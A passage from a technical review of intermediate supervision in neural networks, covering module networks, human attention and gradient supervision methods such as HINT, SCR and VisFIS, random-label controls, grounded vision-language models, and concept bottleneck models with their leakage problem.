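and lower is better. A score of zero is impossible when several spans are correct, because they have to share a total weight of one. With three correct spans, the best possible score is 3 ln 3, or about 3.3. Missing one almost entirely, with a weight of 0.001, adds 6.9 for that span alone.

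For networks that had learned to parse from 4,000 questions with labelled programs, module labels improved the overall score from 11.2 to 6.5 but barely changed answer F1, which went from 65.3 to 65.7. The labels covered only `find-num` and `find-date`, which look up the number or date belonging to each selected span. But `find` also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6, as did `filter`, from 16.9 to 10.7, probably because `find-num` works from the weights that earlier modules pass on, so gradients from errors in the looked-up numbers also reach those modules. Something similar may have happened on images, where agreement for an unlabelled module that checks relations between objects rose from 0.37 to 0.42.

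*Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* used simple rules instead of annotators to generate program labels for 2,000 of the 20,000 training questions and module-output labels for 1,000 of those 2,000. For "How many yards was the longest touchdown?", the rule finds every occurrence of "touchdown" in the passage and takes the number nearest each one as that touchdown's length. Some of these labels are wrong, but each includes all the touchdowns, whereas the answer gives only the length of the longest.

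In that work, the module labels raised answer F1 from 76.3 to 77.4 with the language model BERT as the encoder, and from 71.8 to 73.1 with a smaller encoder. Another auxiliary loss, which used no labels, had a much larger effect. It rewarded the network for looking up numbers, dates and other details within ten words of the event they belong to. Removing it lowered F1 with the smaller encoder from 73.1 to 57.3, and training with BERT failed. A general hint about where to look therefore provided much of the help the network needed, and the experimenters could give that hint without knowing the correct output for any question.

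The researchers had also selected questions that their modules could handle. They warn that training on other questions harms the modules, because the answer loss pushes the modules toward answers that their intended operations cannot produce. More answer data can therefore lower agreement if the set of modules is too small to handle the questions.

### Why generalisation differed between images and text

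Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether networks with better agreement generalise better to new kinds of programs. For text, they trained on questions that involve a maximum or "greater than" and tested on questions that involve a minimum or "less than", supplying the correct programs throughout. Answer F1 was 32.3 without module labels and 78.3 with them. For images, they tried three splits, in which the test programs were longer, used `filter` more often, or combined modules that had not occurred together in training. On these splits, the network with the lowest agreement tended to generalise best.

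The text result follows quite directly from how `find-max-num` works. It has no weights of its own. It takes the distribution of numbers from `find-num` and computes how likely each is to be the largest of three random draws. Suppose a passage mentions touchdown runs of 3, 20 and 32 yards. If `find` correctly gives each a third of the weight, the probability that 32 is the largest draw is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 0.70. If `find` gives all the weight to the 32-yard run, the probability is 1. So on questions about the longest run, the answer loss is lower for the faulty `find` (0) than for the correct one (0.35). When a test question asks for the shortest run, the faulty version still returns 32, while the correct one gives 3 yards a probability of 0.70. Answering that question requires the information about the other runs that answer-only training discards and the labels restore.

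The image splits recombine familiar modules without adding new operations. An expressive counter that already gets the number from the box vectors can often keep doing so in a longer program, whatever `find` returns. A network with a restricted counter depends on every module before it. With agreement at 0.47, those modules make many errors, and longer programs give the errors more chances to compound. Readable steps can therefore be a disadvantage when the answer depends entirely on them and they are often wrong.

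The two comparisons also differ in design, because the text comparison changed only the module labels, while the three image networks had different counters. Only one of the image networks had labels and isolated words, so the poorer generalisation may come from the architecture rather than the labels. A fairer image test would keep the restricted counter, compare networks with and without labels, and hold out an operation, for instance by training on "more than" and testing on "fewer than".

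### Labels from scene graphs

*Detection-based Intermediate Supervision for Visual Question Answering* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) obtains labels for whole programs on GQA. Each GQA training image comes with a scene graph, a record of its objects, their properties and their relations. A language model translates the question into a program, and handwritten rules run that program on the scene graph to get the correct output of every step.

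An earlier network of this kind, the Meta Module Network, labelled only one object per step, even if several matched. It also spread the label over any box that overlapped the right one, so a label for a napkin put some weight on the table beneath it. Liu and colleagues instead train a small decoder to output the coordinates of up to four matching objects, or a word such as "true" when the step requires one. The auxiliary loss penalises errors in this output, and they remove the decoder after training.

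Accuracy on GQA's development test was 58.75% with the weight of the auxiliary loss at 0, 59.97% at 0.5, 59.47% at 0.75 and 59.74% at 1. The uneven pattern suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point are noise, but accuracy was higher at every nonzero weight than at 0. Adding more detail to the labels did not help further. When the decoder also had to name each object, accuracy fell to 59.85% if the name came after the coordinates and 59.40% if it came before them. Liu and colleagues suspect that the extra task made training focus less on the answers.

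The difference was larger in a test of consistency, which measures how often a network that answers a composed question correctly also answers all its sub-questions correctly when asked them separately. For questions with at least three sub-questions, the score was 48.9%, against 34.0% for the Meta Module Network. When both networks also trained on sub-questions, the gap shrank from 14.9 points to 7.1, so ordinary question-and-answer pairs can replace part of what the labels provide.

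A consistent network can answer the sub-questions but may not have used those answers to reach the final one. Each step of the program is a hidden vector rather than a set of box probabilities, and each layer uses the image again, so the network could easily bypass the sub-answers. The decoder also receives the image, so the boxes it outputs may partly reflect its own processing.

### Whether people can foresee failures

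Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, used human evaluators to test whether module outputs help a person judge if an answer can be trusted. Their network, Stack-NMN, runs all its modules at each step and averages the results using learned weights, so it can learn its programs from answers alone. It can also learn them from labels for which module to use at each step, but these labels don't specify what the module should output.

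The evaluators saw which words and image regions the network attended to at each step. In one task, they also saw the answer and rated how clearly they understood the process, from 1 to 4. In the other, they judged whether the network had answered correctly without seeing its answer. Half the cases were failures, so guessing would score 50%. The comparison included MAC, a network that works in steps but has no named modules.

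| Network | Accuracy (%) | Clarity (1–4) | Failures and successes judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, program labels | 96.5 | 3.47 | 54.5 ± 6.9 |
| Stack-NMN, answers only | 93.0 | 3.33 | 62.5 ± 6.7 |
| MAC | 98.9 | 2.46 | 56.5 ± 6.9 |

Program labels made the network more accurate and its steps slightly clearer to the evaluators, but any improvement in the evaluators' predictions was small enough to be due to chance. Hu and colleagues suggest that a network trained on expert programs may display a sequence of steps that is intuitive but is not how it solves the problem.

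However, the evidence for this is weak. The two versions differ by 8 points, and combining their 95% intervals gives a range from about −2 to 18. The study does show that clarity ratings cannot replace a test of prediction, since MAC scored a full point lower on clarity but about the same on prediction. No participant saw a network with labelled module outputs, so the study does not show whether the higher agreement that Subramanian and colleagues achieved would help people spot failures.

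### Programs that call large models

The networks above date from 2018 to 2023. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) describes later systems, such as VisProg and ViperGPT, that prompt a language model to write the program and use ready-made vision models to carry out its steps. These systems need no labelled programs, but their vision models have not been trained on the task at hand, and correct outputs for the individual steps are usually unavailable.

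Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, train these vision models from final answers alone. VisProg normally keeps only the most likely box at each step, which blocks the gradient. Their method keeps all the candidates and computes

`P(answer) = Σ_k P(answer | crop k) · P(box k)`

Rules of probability then combine the answers to the sub-questions. This raised accuracy from 73.6% to 81.2% on NLVR2 and from 51.0% to 54.7% on GQA.

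Wan and colleagues also compare their method, which trains on answers alone, with one that trains each step on labels from an already trained teacher network. With the same 2-billion-parameter vision-language model, accuracy on GQA was 58.0% from answers alone and 57.7% from teacher labels. On questions from another dataset, without further training, it was 44.7% and 42.5%. The researchers attribute the difference to errors in the teacher's labels. The result is therefore evidence against noisy labels, and testing correct labels would require a comparison with labels from GQA's scene graphs.

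Training on answers brings back the ambiguity of the older networks. In one example from Wan and colleagues, the question is whether a laptop or a chair is made of plastic. The program queries the model about each object separately and combines the probabilities p and q as 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If the correct answer is "yes", the loss pushes both p and q up, even when only the chair is plastic. Wan and colleagues inspected 100 examples per dataset by hand and found that the share of errors caused by vision models fell by 6 to 24 percentage points. But they counted only the causes of wrong answers, so the result would not reveal a faulty step behind a right answer. The program is also less accurate than the same vision-language model answering the whole question directly, which scored 63.2% on GQA without any training on the task.

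Other recent models choose when to crop or rotate an image. Researchers train them by reinforcement learning, which favours the attempts that earn the highest reward. An extra reward for a good intermediate step plays the role of an auxiliary loss. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives such a reward when a second model judges that a crop shows something useful for the question, so annotators do not need to draw boxes. In the paper's tests, replacing an accuracy-only reward with the combined reward raised average scores from 67.5 to 69.7 on perception benchmarks and from 51.2 to 54.2 on reasoning benchmarks.

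CodeV and an earlier model, DeepEyes, both have 7 billion parameters, and both answered 84.8% of the questions correctly on V\*, a benchmark about small objects in large photographs. CodeV answered correctly and made at least one crop showing a relevant object on 68.0% of all questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes. The two models had different training data, so the reward may not account for the whole difference. On the harder HRBench-8K, CodeV answered 71.3% of the questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and made a relevant crop on only 13.3% of all questions.

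Hou and colleagues then masked every crop to test whether the models depended on them. CodeV's written reasoning changed in 86% of cases and its next action in 49%, but its answer changed in only 10%. DeepEyes changed its answer in 5%. The researchers conclude that CodeV relies on its crops, but the figures support this much better for the reasoning text than for the answer. The model still had the original photograph and often switched to another way of answering. The expressive counter has the same weakness, since a final step with access to the whole image can work without the supervised step.

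*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) first rewards only the correct use of tools such as zooming and rotating, and then only accurate answers, to keep the two goals from conflicting. As with pretraining on GQA, the later stage does not require the steps to keep their earlier form. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) sets a stricter standard than whether a crop is relevant, because the text the model writes next must also fit the crop, even when the crop misses its target. *Vis2State* (2026) has a program compute the answer from a written description of the problem without access to the image, so the answer cannot come directly from the image.

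## Labels for where the model looks

Nearly all question-answering networks weight the parts of an image by relevance to the question, though most have no named modules whose outputs an annotator could label. People can mark the parts they would look at, and researchers have used these marks to supervise two quantities, attention and gradient-based importance.

The network in most of the early experiments is the Bottom-up Top-down model, or UpDn. An object detector proposes regions, typically 36, and describes region i with a vector v_i. The network compares each vector with the question and gives it an attention weight a_i. The weights add up to one, and the later layers receive the weighted sum

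`v = Σ a_i v_i`

The later layers combine the weighted sum of the image regions with the question and score each candidate answer. An attention weight therefore measures how much of a region enters the sum, but not how much the later layers use it. If almost all the bananas in the training questions are yellow, a network can put all its attention weight on a green banana and still answer "yellow" because of the wording of the question.

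Gradient-based importance starts from the answer instead:

`S(a, v_i) = Σ_k ∂P(a) / ∂v_ik`

P(a) is the score of answer a, and v_ik is the k-th number in the vector of region i. S is the rate at which the score changes when all the numbers in that vector increase equally. S would be close to zero for the green banana, because changing that region hardly changes the answer. In principle, this makes S a better guide than attention to how much the answer depends on a region. However, S measures only the effect of tiny changes in one direction, and its positive and negative terms can cancel out.

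### Training attention on human maps

Many of the labels come from the VQA-HAT dataset. Its annotators were shown a question and a blurred image, and they sharpened the regions they needed to answer the question. The dataset has maps of these regions for 58,475 training questions. To compare two maps, researchers divide each into a grid, rank the cells by weight, and correlate the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the cells are in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Maps that different people made for the same question have an average correlation of 0.623.

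Qiao, Dong and Xu (2017), in *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, trained a network to predict these maps. The predicted maps had a correlation of 0.668 with the human maps, higher than the correlation between different people's maps. This is probably because a map close to the average of people's maps resembles each person's map more than those maps resemble each other. They then generated maps for every question in VQAv2, a large dataset of questions about photographs, and trained a second network on both the answers and the maps, using squared error to penalize differences from the generated maps. Accuracy rose from 61.84% to 61.99%.

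A gain of that size could be chance variation between training runs. The auxiliary loss also may not make the model's own attention more human-like. The model weights the image with its original attention maps, but the loss applies to a single map that a small recurrent network makes by merging them. That network could learn to produce a human-like map from attention that is not human-like.

Zhang, Niebles and Soto (2018), in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining*, applied the loss to the attention itself and needed no new annotation. Their labels come from Visual Genome, a dataset whose images already have object boxes and short descriptions of regions. For each question, a rule picks the region whose description shares the most nouns and verbs with the question and answer (at least two), and the objects that either of them names.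 This produced labels for about 700,000 of a million questions. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the label P and the attention Q:

`KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i P_i ln(P_i / Q_i)`

This loss has the same gradient as cross-entropy but falls to zero when the two maps match. The researchers reduced its weight from 1 to 0 over training so that the network could depart from the labels later, because people disagree about which regions matter. The table shows results for two existing networks, MCB and MFH.

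| Network | Accuracy on VQAv2 (%) | Rank correlation with VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|
| MCB | 62.27 | 0.276 |
| MCB, declining weight | 62.24 | 0.517 |
| MCB, constant weight | 60.51 | 0.580 |
| MFH | 66.17 | 0.354 |
| MFH, declining weight | 66.31 | 0.483 |

The labels greatly increased agreement. They left accuracy unchanged except when the auxiliary loss had a constant weight, which brought MCB close to the level of agreement between people but lowered its accuracy by almost two points. With the declining weight, the network kept about four fifths of that gain in agreement, so reducing the weight did not undo the effect of the auxiliary loss here.

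### HINT and the ranking loss

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, asked whether such supervision makes a network rely on the image. They used VQA-CP, which rearranges VQA data so that the common answers differ between training and test. "Tennis" might be the usual answer to "What sport …?" in training and "volleyball" in the test, so a network that has only learned the common answers does badly. Training UpDn's attention on human maps did not raise its score, which was 39.4% with the maps and 39.5% without them.

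The researchers argue that this happens because later layers can ignore the attended regions. To check this, they masked one region at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights was only 0.10, compared with 0.48 for gradient-based importance. They therefore supervised the gradients, in a method called Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT).

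HINT first gives each region a human importance, E_in / (E_in + E_out), where E_in and E_out are the average values of the human map inside and outside the region's box. The loss is

`L = Σ_((r′, r) ∈ M) |α_r′ − α_r| + λ · L_answer`

where α_r is the gradient-based importance of region r for the correct answer, and M contains the pairs of regions that the network and the human map put in opposite orders. The weight λ multiplies the answer loss here. Suppose the human map ranks a mug above a lamp and the lamp above the wall, and the network's importances are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Only the mug and the lamp are in the wrong order, so the penalty is 0.3.

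Because α is a gradient, training has to compute the gradient of a gradient. The correction then reaches the layers between the attended regions and the answer, which a loss on attention cannot do. However, the ranking term also shrinks when all the importances move towards zero, which would make the answer depend less on the image.

With human maps for about 6% of the data, HINT raised accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7% on VQA-CP and from 62.9% to 63.4% on ordinary VQAv2. The rank correlation between gradient-based importance and human maps rose from −0.09 to 0.18, which is still low.

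Selvaraju and colleagues also studied trust, mainly with networks that write captions. Forty-two online workers made 1,000 judgements on 200 pairs of heat maps. Each pair showed which regions two networks used for one word of the same correct caption. Asked which network seemed more reasonable, the workers preferred the HINT network in 49.9% of cases and the original in 33.1%. In a smaller comparison of attention maps for question answering, the figures were 31% and 16.5%.

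The workers saw heat maps for the correct caption even if a network would have written a different one. The study therefore measures how convincing the maps look, not whether they help people tell a right answer from a wrong one, which Hu and colleagues tested in their study of module networks.

### Self-critical reasoning

The right region of an image can strongly influence a network toward the right answer, and even more strongly toward a wrong one. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) gives the example of a man eating a banana. The network answers "hot dog", which is a more common answer in training than "banana", and the banana is the region that most supports that answer.

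Their method, SCR, starts from a set I of six detected objects that probably include the one that matters. One loss requires some object in I to influence the correct answer c at least as much as every object outside I:

`L_infl = min_(i ∈ I) Σ_(j ∉ I) max(S(c, v_j) − S(c, v_i), 0)`

Call the object that attains this minimum v\*. A second loss takes the set B of up to five wrong answers that the network scores above the correct one, and penalises their sensitivity to the same object:

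`L_crit = Σ_(a ∈ B) w(a) · (S(a, v*) − S(c, v*))`

The weight w(a) is small when a means nearly the same as the correct answer, so the penalty for favoring "cattle" over "cow" is small. For a photograph of a bathroom, the two losses together should make the sink count towards "bathroom" and against "bedroom".

On VQA-CP, SCR scored 49.2% with regions from VQA-HAT and 49.5% with regions derived from people's written explanations. It scored 48.5% when Wu and Mooney took the objects from the nouns in the question and answer, which requires no human region annotation. These automatic sets contained only 54–57% of the objects in the human-based sets, so the method evidently worked even with quite poor labels.

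They also measured how often the network gave a wrong answer that was more sensitive to v\* than the correct answer was. This fell from 35.5% of test questions to about 20%. Having fewer wrong answers overall accounts for part of the fall, but the drop in errors is too small to explain all of it.

### The random-label control

If HINT and SCR work by directing the network to the right regions, they should fail when the labels mark the wrong ones. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They fine-tuned a trained UpDn network with each loss, using either the human-based labels or one of three replacements. The irrelevant labels reversed the human scores, so the loss favoured the regions that people ignored. The other two sets were random scores, one fixed at the start and the other redrawn on every pass through the data.

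Before fine-tuning, the network scored 64.4% on VQAv2 and 40.1% on VQA-CPv2, the version of VQA-CP built from VQAv2. The table shows its accuracy after fine-tuning, averaged over five runs.

| Region labels | HINT, VQA-CPv2 (%) | SCR, VQA-CPv2 (%) | HINT, VQAv2 (%) | SCR, VQAv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-based | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
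| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

The choice of labels made no significant difference on VQA-CPv2. The networks trained with human-based labels and those trained with the other labels were both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the losses act as regularisers, which make the network rely less on the common training answers. Nearly all the improvement came from yes-or-no questions, where "no" is more common in training and "yes" is more common in the test. Accuracy on these questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with HINT and to 70.3% with SCR, but changed by less than two points on questions about numbers and on all others. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to about 75%. Relying less on the common training answers raises accuracy when the test reverses which answers are common and lowers it otherwise, which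 fits the fall on VQAv2.

If this explanation is right, a penalty without any region labels should work too. The researchers tried

`L = BCE(P, t) + λ · BCE(P, 0)`

where BCE is cross-entropy applied to each candidate answer's score separately, P holds the scores, and t holds their correct values. The second term pushes every score towards zero, including that of the right answer. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, it raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 to 48.9%.

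With HINT, human-based labels raised the rank correlation with human maps from 0.01 to 0.10, while random labels raised it to only about 0.05. With SCR, the correlation was lower for relevant labels (0.03) than for irrelevant ones (0.06). Even with relevant labels, 70% of correct answers with HINT and 80% with SCR were improperly grounded, meaning that the region with the largest gradient was not among the three that people considered most relevant.

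The control shows that a higher score on VQA-CPv2 is no evidence that a network looks in the right place. It is weaker evidence that region labels don't help, because the overall scores may hide a benefit. On questions not answered by yes, no or a number, SCR scored 48.0% with human-based labels and 45.1% with random ones, but it did enough better with random labels on yes-or-no questions to make up the difference. On VQAv2, HINT scored almost two points higher with human-based labels than with random ones.

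The drop on VQAv2 is also hard to attribute to the losses alone, since the fine-tuning used only questions with region labels, which for HINT were 9% of the data. When HINT was fine-tuned on the whole training set, as in the original paper, accuracy rose slightly. Shrestha and colleagues recommend also reporting accuracy on the training questions and building synthetic datasets in which every question has correct region labels.

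### VisFIS: when the right labels mattered

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, adopted the random-label control and found a method that passes it. They add four losses to the answer loss, all based on a division of the regions into important and unimportant ones:

- **Sufficiency:** hide the unimportant regions and penalise a wrong answer, using cross-entropy.
- **Uncertainty:** hide the important regions and penalise the KL divergence between the network's output and equal probabilities for all answers.
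- **Alignment:** reward a high cosine similarity between gradient-based importance and the human scores.
- **Invariance:** penalise the total absolute importance of the unimportant regions.

HINT and SCR supervise only gradients, whereas the sufficiency and uncertainty losses train the network on what to answer when the evidence is present and when it is missing. To hide a region, the method replaces its vector with one of all −1s.

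The main tests used UpDn on two datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes and exact labels, and GQA supplied about 100,000 training questions. Each dataset had one test set with the same mix of answers as the training data and another with a different mix.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI, same mix (%) | CLEVR-XAI, shifted (%) | GQA, same mix (%) | GQA, shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71.4 | 36.8 | 51.8 | 31.8 |
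| Answers, with random regions hidden | 71.7 | 39.1 | 51.6 | 31.7 |
| HINT's loss | 71.3 | 38.0 | 51.4 | 32.0 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 | 43.8 | 54.8 | 34.9 |
| VisFIS, random labels | 69.7 | 33.3 | 49.8 | 29.9 |

With correct labels, accuracy improved on both kinds of test, including the one where the mix of answers stays the same as in training. Weakening the model's preference for common training answers would not be expected to help there by itself. Gains were smaller with LXMERT, a stronger model, whose accuracy rose from 73.8% to 74.8% on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test.

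The fall below the baseline when labels are random overstates how much correct labels contribute. Fixed random labels do harm, because they may hide the object in question throughout training while the sufficiency loss still penalises wrong answers. Hiding a new random set of regions each time is a fairer comparison, because it regularises training in a similar way without labels. On the shifted CLEVR-XAI test, VisFIS scores 4.7 points higher than this comparison, but training with the sufficiency loss alone scores only 1.8 points higher.

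Each loss also helped on its own. On the same test, alignment added 4.8 points to the baseline, sufficiency 4.1, invariance 2.1 and uncertainty 1.5, while all four together added 7.0. Ying and colleagues also gave random labels to one loss at a time and kept the correct labels for the other three. Accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7% with random labels for sufficiency, to 39.6% for alignment and to 41.9% for uncertainty. With random labels for invariance, accuracy was 44.2%, so that loss seems to help for reasons unrelated to which regions matter.

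The paper also examines how accuracy relates to the plausibility and faithfulness of an explanation, which here is a ranking of regions by importance. Plausibility is how well the ranking agrees with the human scores, measured by rank correlation. Faithfulness is how much the network depends on the top-ranked regions. The paper tests this only through the network's confidence, which should stay about the same when all other regions are hidden and drop when the top-ranked ones are.

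Across four million predictions on CLEVR-XAI, plausibility predicted accuracy when the explanation was also faithful. Among the most faithful explanations, the network's accuracy rose from about 12.5% at the lowest plausibility to about 90% at the highest. Among unfaithful ones, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy. Ying and colleagues suggest that region labels help by making faithful explanations more plausible, but note that the trends may not be causal.

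A human-like heat map is therefore a reason to trust a network's answer only if the highlighted regions demonstrably affect it. The most accurate network also did not have the most human-like explanations. Average plausibility was 0.29 for the baseline, 0.37 with the alignment loss alone and 0.23 for VisFIS.

These experiments also complicate HINT's case against attention. In UpDn networks trained with random regions hidden, hiding the regions with the most attention lowered confidence by an average of 20 percentage points, while hiding those with the largest gradients lowered it by 13. The way a network is trained may therefore affect whether attention or gradients better reflect what it uses, so this is worth testing for each network.

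### Vision-language models

In a vision-language model, each patch of the image becomes a token, and each word of the answer attends to these tokens in every layer. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki supervise this attention in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025). They average the attention from the last answer token over all the heads in a layer, compute its KL divergence from a target map, and average the result over the layers. The target map marks the crossings for a question about how often two lines cross, and the line itself for a question about whether a line connects two points.

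Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, on answers alone gave 62.6% accuracy on counting crossings and 53.8% on tracing lines. Adding the attention loss raised these to 70.2% and 62.2%. The crossing test had only about 240 images, so the gain there was about 18 more correct answers. On RefCOCO, where the model draws a box around an object that a phrase describes, the loss added less than a point to scores that were already around 90%.

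Before training with the attention loss, crossings received less attention than the average patch, and afterwards they received more. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki take this as evidence that the crossings now influence the answer more, but attention alone doesn't establish that. Their main experiments compare the method with ordinary fine-tuning but not with training on random maps, which would show how much of the gain comes from marking the right patches. There is some reason to expect the content of the maps to matter, because the targets in these tasks mark the things the model has to count or follow, whereas a VQA-HAT map often marks only the general area.

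Labels that are correct by human standards may not suit the model. In *Foveated Reasoning* (2026), a model chooses parts of an image to view at higher resolution. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 59.6% when trained on boxes drawn by people and 62.3% when trained on boxes generated by another vision-language model. The paper suggests that people draw one tight box around the relevant object, while the model may benefit from more context or several glimpses. Both sources of labels are plausible, so comparing them cannot replace a random-label control. In projects that train latent visual tokens to match a crop of the marked region, the corresponding control uses dummy tokens.

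Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the control in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*. They recorded eye movements in 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects or searched crowded images. They then gave a large model each image and question, with the list of points where the person had looked, and the model wrote reasoning that tied each step to a point in the image. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to imitate this reasoning. For the control, they shuffled the lists of points between examples.

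| Gaze given to the large model | Accuracy (%) | Match with human gaze (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 0.71 |
| Every point, one step each | 55.9 | 1.04 |
| Every point, shuffled | 55.8 | 0.01 |
| Points as optional suggestions | 65.3 | 0.84 |

The last column measures, in bits, how well the model's points predict where people looked. Each extra bit doubles the likelihood of the human points. When the large model had to explain every point, its answers were no more accurate with real gaze than with gaze from the wrong example, and both were far less accurate than with no gaze. Unlike accuracy, the match with human gaze depended almost entirely on having the right labels.

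Using gaze as an optional suggestion gave the best accuracy at this stage, by about one point. After reinforcement learning on answers, the versions with optional gaze and with no gaze both scored 68.8%, but they still differed in agreement. A language model that judged the reasoning steps found the point on or near its target in 84.1% of cases with gaze and 79.8% without. The labels' effect on agreement lasted even though Sarch and colleagues did not use gaze in the reinforcement learning.

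These scores do not measure whether the answer depends on the points. The shuffled control also covers only the version that explains every point, so optional suggestions from the wrong person's gaze might have worked just as well.

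## Models that answer only from the labelled state

Many of the networks described so far, such as the one with the expressive counter, could answer without using the supervised state. An architecture can prevent this by computing the answer from the supervised state and giving the final step no other access to the image.

The input is x, an ordinary hidden layer is h, the predicted state is ĉ and the answer is y. The table compares this design, the bottleneck, with two others that use the same labels.

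| Design | How the network computes its outputs | Effect of editing ĉ |
|---|---|---|
| Side branch | `ĉ = g(h(x))` and `y = f(h(x))` | None |
| Side channel | `ĉ = g(x)` and `y = f(ĉ, x)` | Unpredictable, because f can get the same information from x |
| Bottleneck | `ĉ = g(x)` and `y = f(ĉ)` | f has only the edited values to work from |

Liu and colleagues added a box decoder as a side branch during training on GQA, then removed it. Its labels could shape h, but the answer did not have to depend on the boxes. In a bottleneck that answers varying questions, f also receives the question.

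### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studied the design on two tasks, each with a fixed question. One task is to grade the severity of arthritis in a knee X-ray from 0 to 3, and the other is to identify which of 200 species a bird belongs to. The state is a list of concepts that people already use for the task. For the X-rays, these are ten features that radiologists had graded, such as bone spurs. For the birds, they are 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wing is black.

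The researchers compared three ways of training:

- **Independent:** train g on the concept labels, and train f separately on the true concepts. Only at test time does f receive the predictions of g.
- **Sequential:** train g on the concept labels first, then train f on its predictions.
- **Joint:** train both together on the answer loss plus λ times the auxiliary loss.

Only joint training lets the answer loss change g. The comparison also included an unrestricted model trained only on answers and a model that predicted the concepts on a side branch.

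| Model | X-ray grade, root mean square error | Bird species, errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Unrestricted | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Side branch | 0.425 | 16.2 |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. On the birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the unrestricted model's, and the other two bottleneck models' rates were over six points higher. The side-branch model had the fewest errors on the birds, so the labels helped there and the restriction lowered accuracy.

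The restriction also made the concepts easier to read from the model. The joint bottleneck got about 97% of the bird attributes right, whereas linear probes on the unrestricted model got about 91%. Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds and changed which background went with which species between training and test. In this test, the joint model's error was 48.2%, compared with 62.7% for the unrestricted model. Because several species share each attribute, the attribute appears against many backgrounds in training, which makes the background a less useful clue to it.

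### Correcting a concept by hand

A person who sees a wrong concept value can correct it and have f recompute the answer. Koh and colleagues simulated this by substituting the recorded true values. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

The independent model was slightly less accurate than the others before any corrections and the most accurate after all ten. Its f was trained on true concepts, which are what the corrections supply. In a sequential or joint model, f is trained on g's predictions, including their recurring errors, so true values differ from the inputs it was trained on. In a joint model trained with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the answers slightly worse.

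Correcting the bird models was harder. In the sequential and joint versions, f receives an unbounded score for each attribute, so there is no obvious value to enter for "the wing is black". The researchers used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". A joint model that passed on probabilities instead of scores responded better to corrections, but its error without corrections was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that used scores.

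Koh and colleagues describe the bird results as optimistic because the results depend on a human expert never misjudging an attribute and on all birds of a species sharing the same attributes. They had set each attribute by majority vote within the species, so a "correction" could supply the species' typical value even where the individual bird differed.

### How a correct concept can hide the reason for an answer

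A bottleneck guarantees that the answer comes from the numbers in the state, but f may not use those numbers in a way that matches their labels. Researchers call this problem leakage, and it can occur because a concept value such as 0.4 can carry more information than a yes or no, and f can use the extra information.

Suppose the question is whether a picture contains a dog or a cat. The concepts are "dog" and "cat", and the four combinations of present and absent are equally common. A jointly trained model might learn the following values for "dog", which are invented for illustration, and an f that answers yes whenever the value exceeds 0.25.

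| In the picture | Value of "dog" | A person reads it as | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | No dog | No |
| Cat only | 0.4 | No dog | Yes |
| Dog only | 0.9 | Dog | Yes |
| Both | 0.9 | Dog | Yes |

Every answer is right, and a person who rounds the "dog" value at 0.5 also reads it correctly every time. But f does not use the "cat" value. It gets its information about cats from the "dog" value, through the difference between 0.1 and 0.4.

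Correcting a value in this model can make its answer wrong. In the picture with only a cat, the true value of "dog" is 0, but replacing 0.4 with 0 changes the answer from yes to no. Changing the value of "cat" does not affect the answer.

The auxiliary loss discourages such values. With cross-entropy, a value of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.51, where 0.1 would give 0.11. But if λ is small, training can still produce such values when they improve the answers, because the higher auxiliary loss adds little to the total.

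In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer yes if either of two concepts is present. With λ at 1, the values for the first concept already varied with the second concept, although rounding them gave about the same concept accuracy as in a model without leakage. With λ at 0.01, the distribution of these values looked more like that of the answer than that of the concept.

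### Evidence of leakage

The clearest sign of leakage is a model that answers better than its concepts should allow. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested for this by giving the X-ray model a single concept and comparing it with a predictor trained on that concept's true value. With only the tenth concept, the jointly trained model had an error of 0.44, compared with 0.80 for the predictor. Using all ten concepts lowered the joint model's error only to 0.42.

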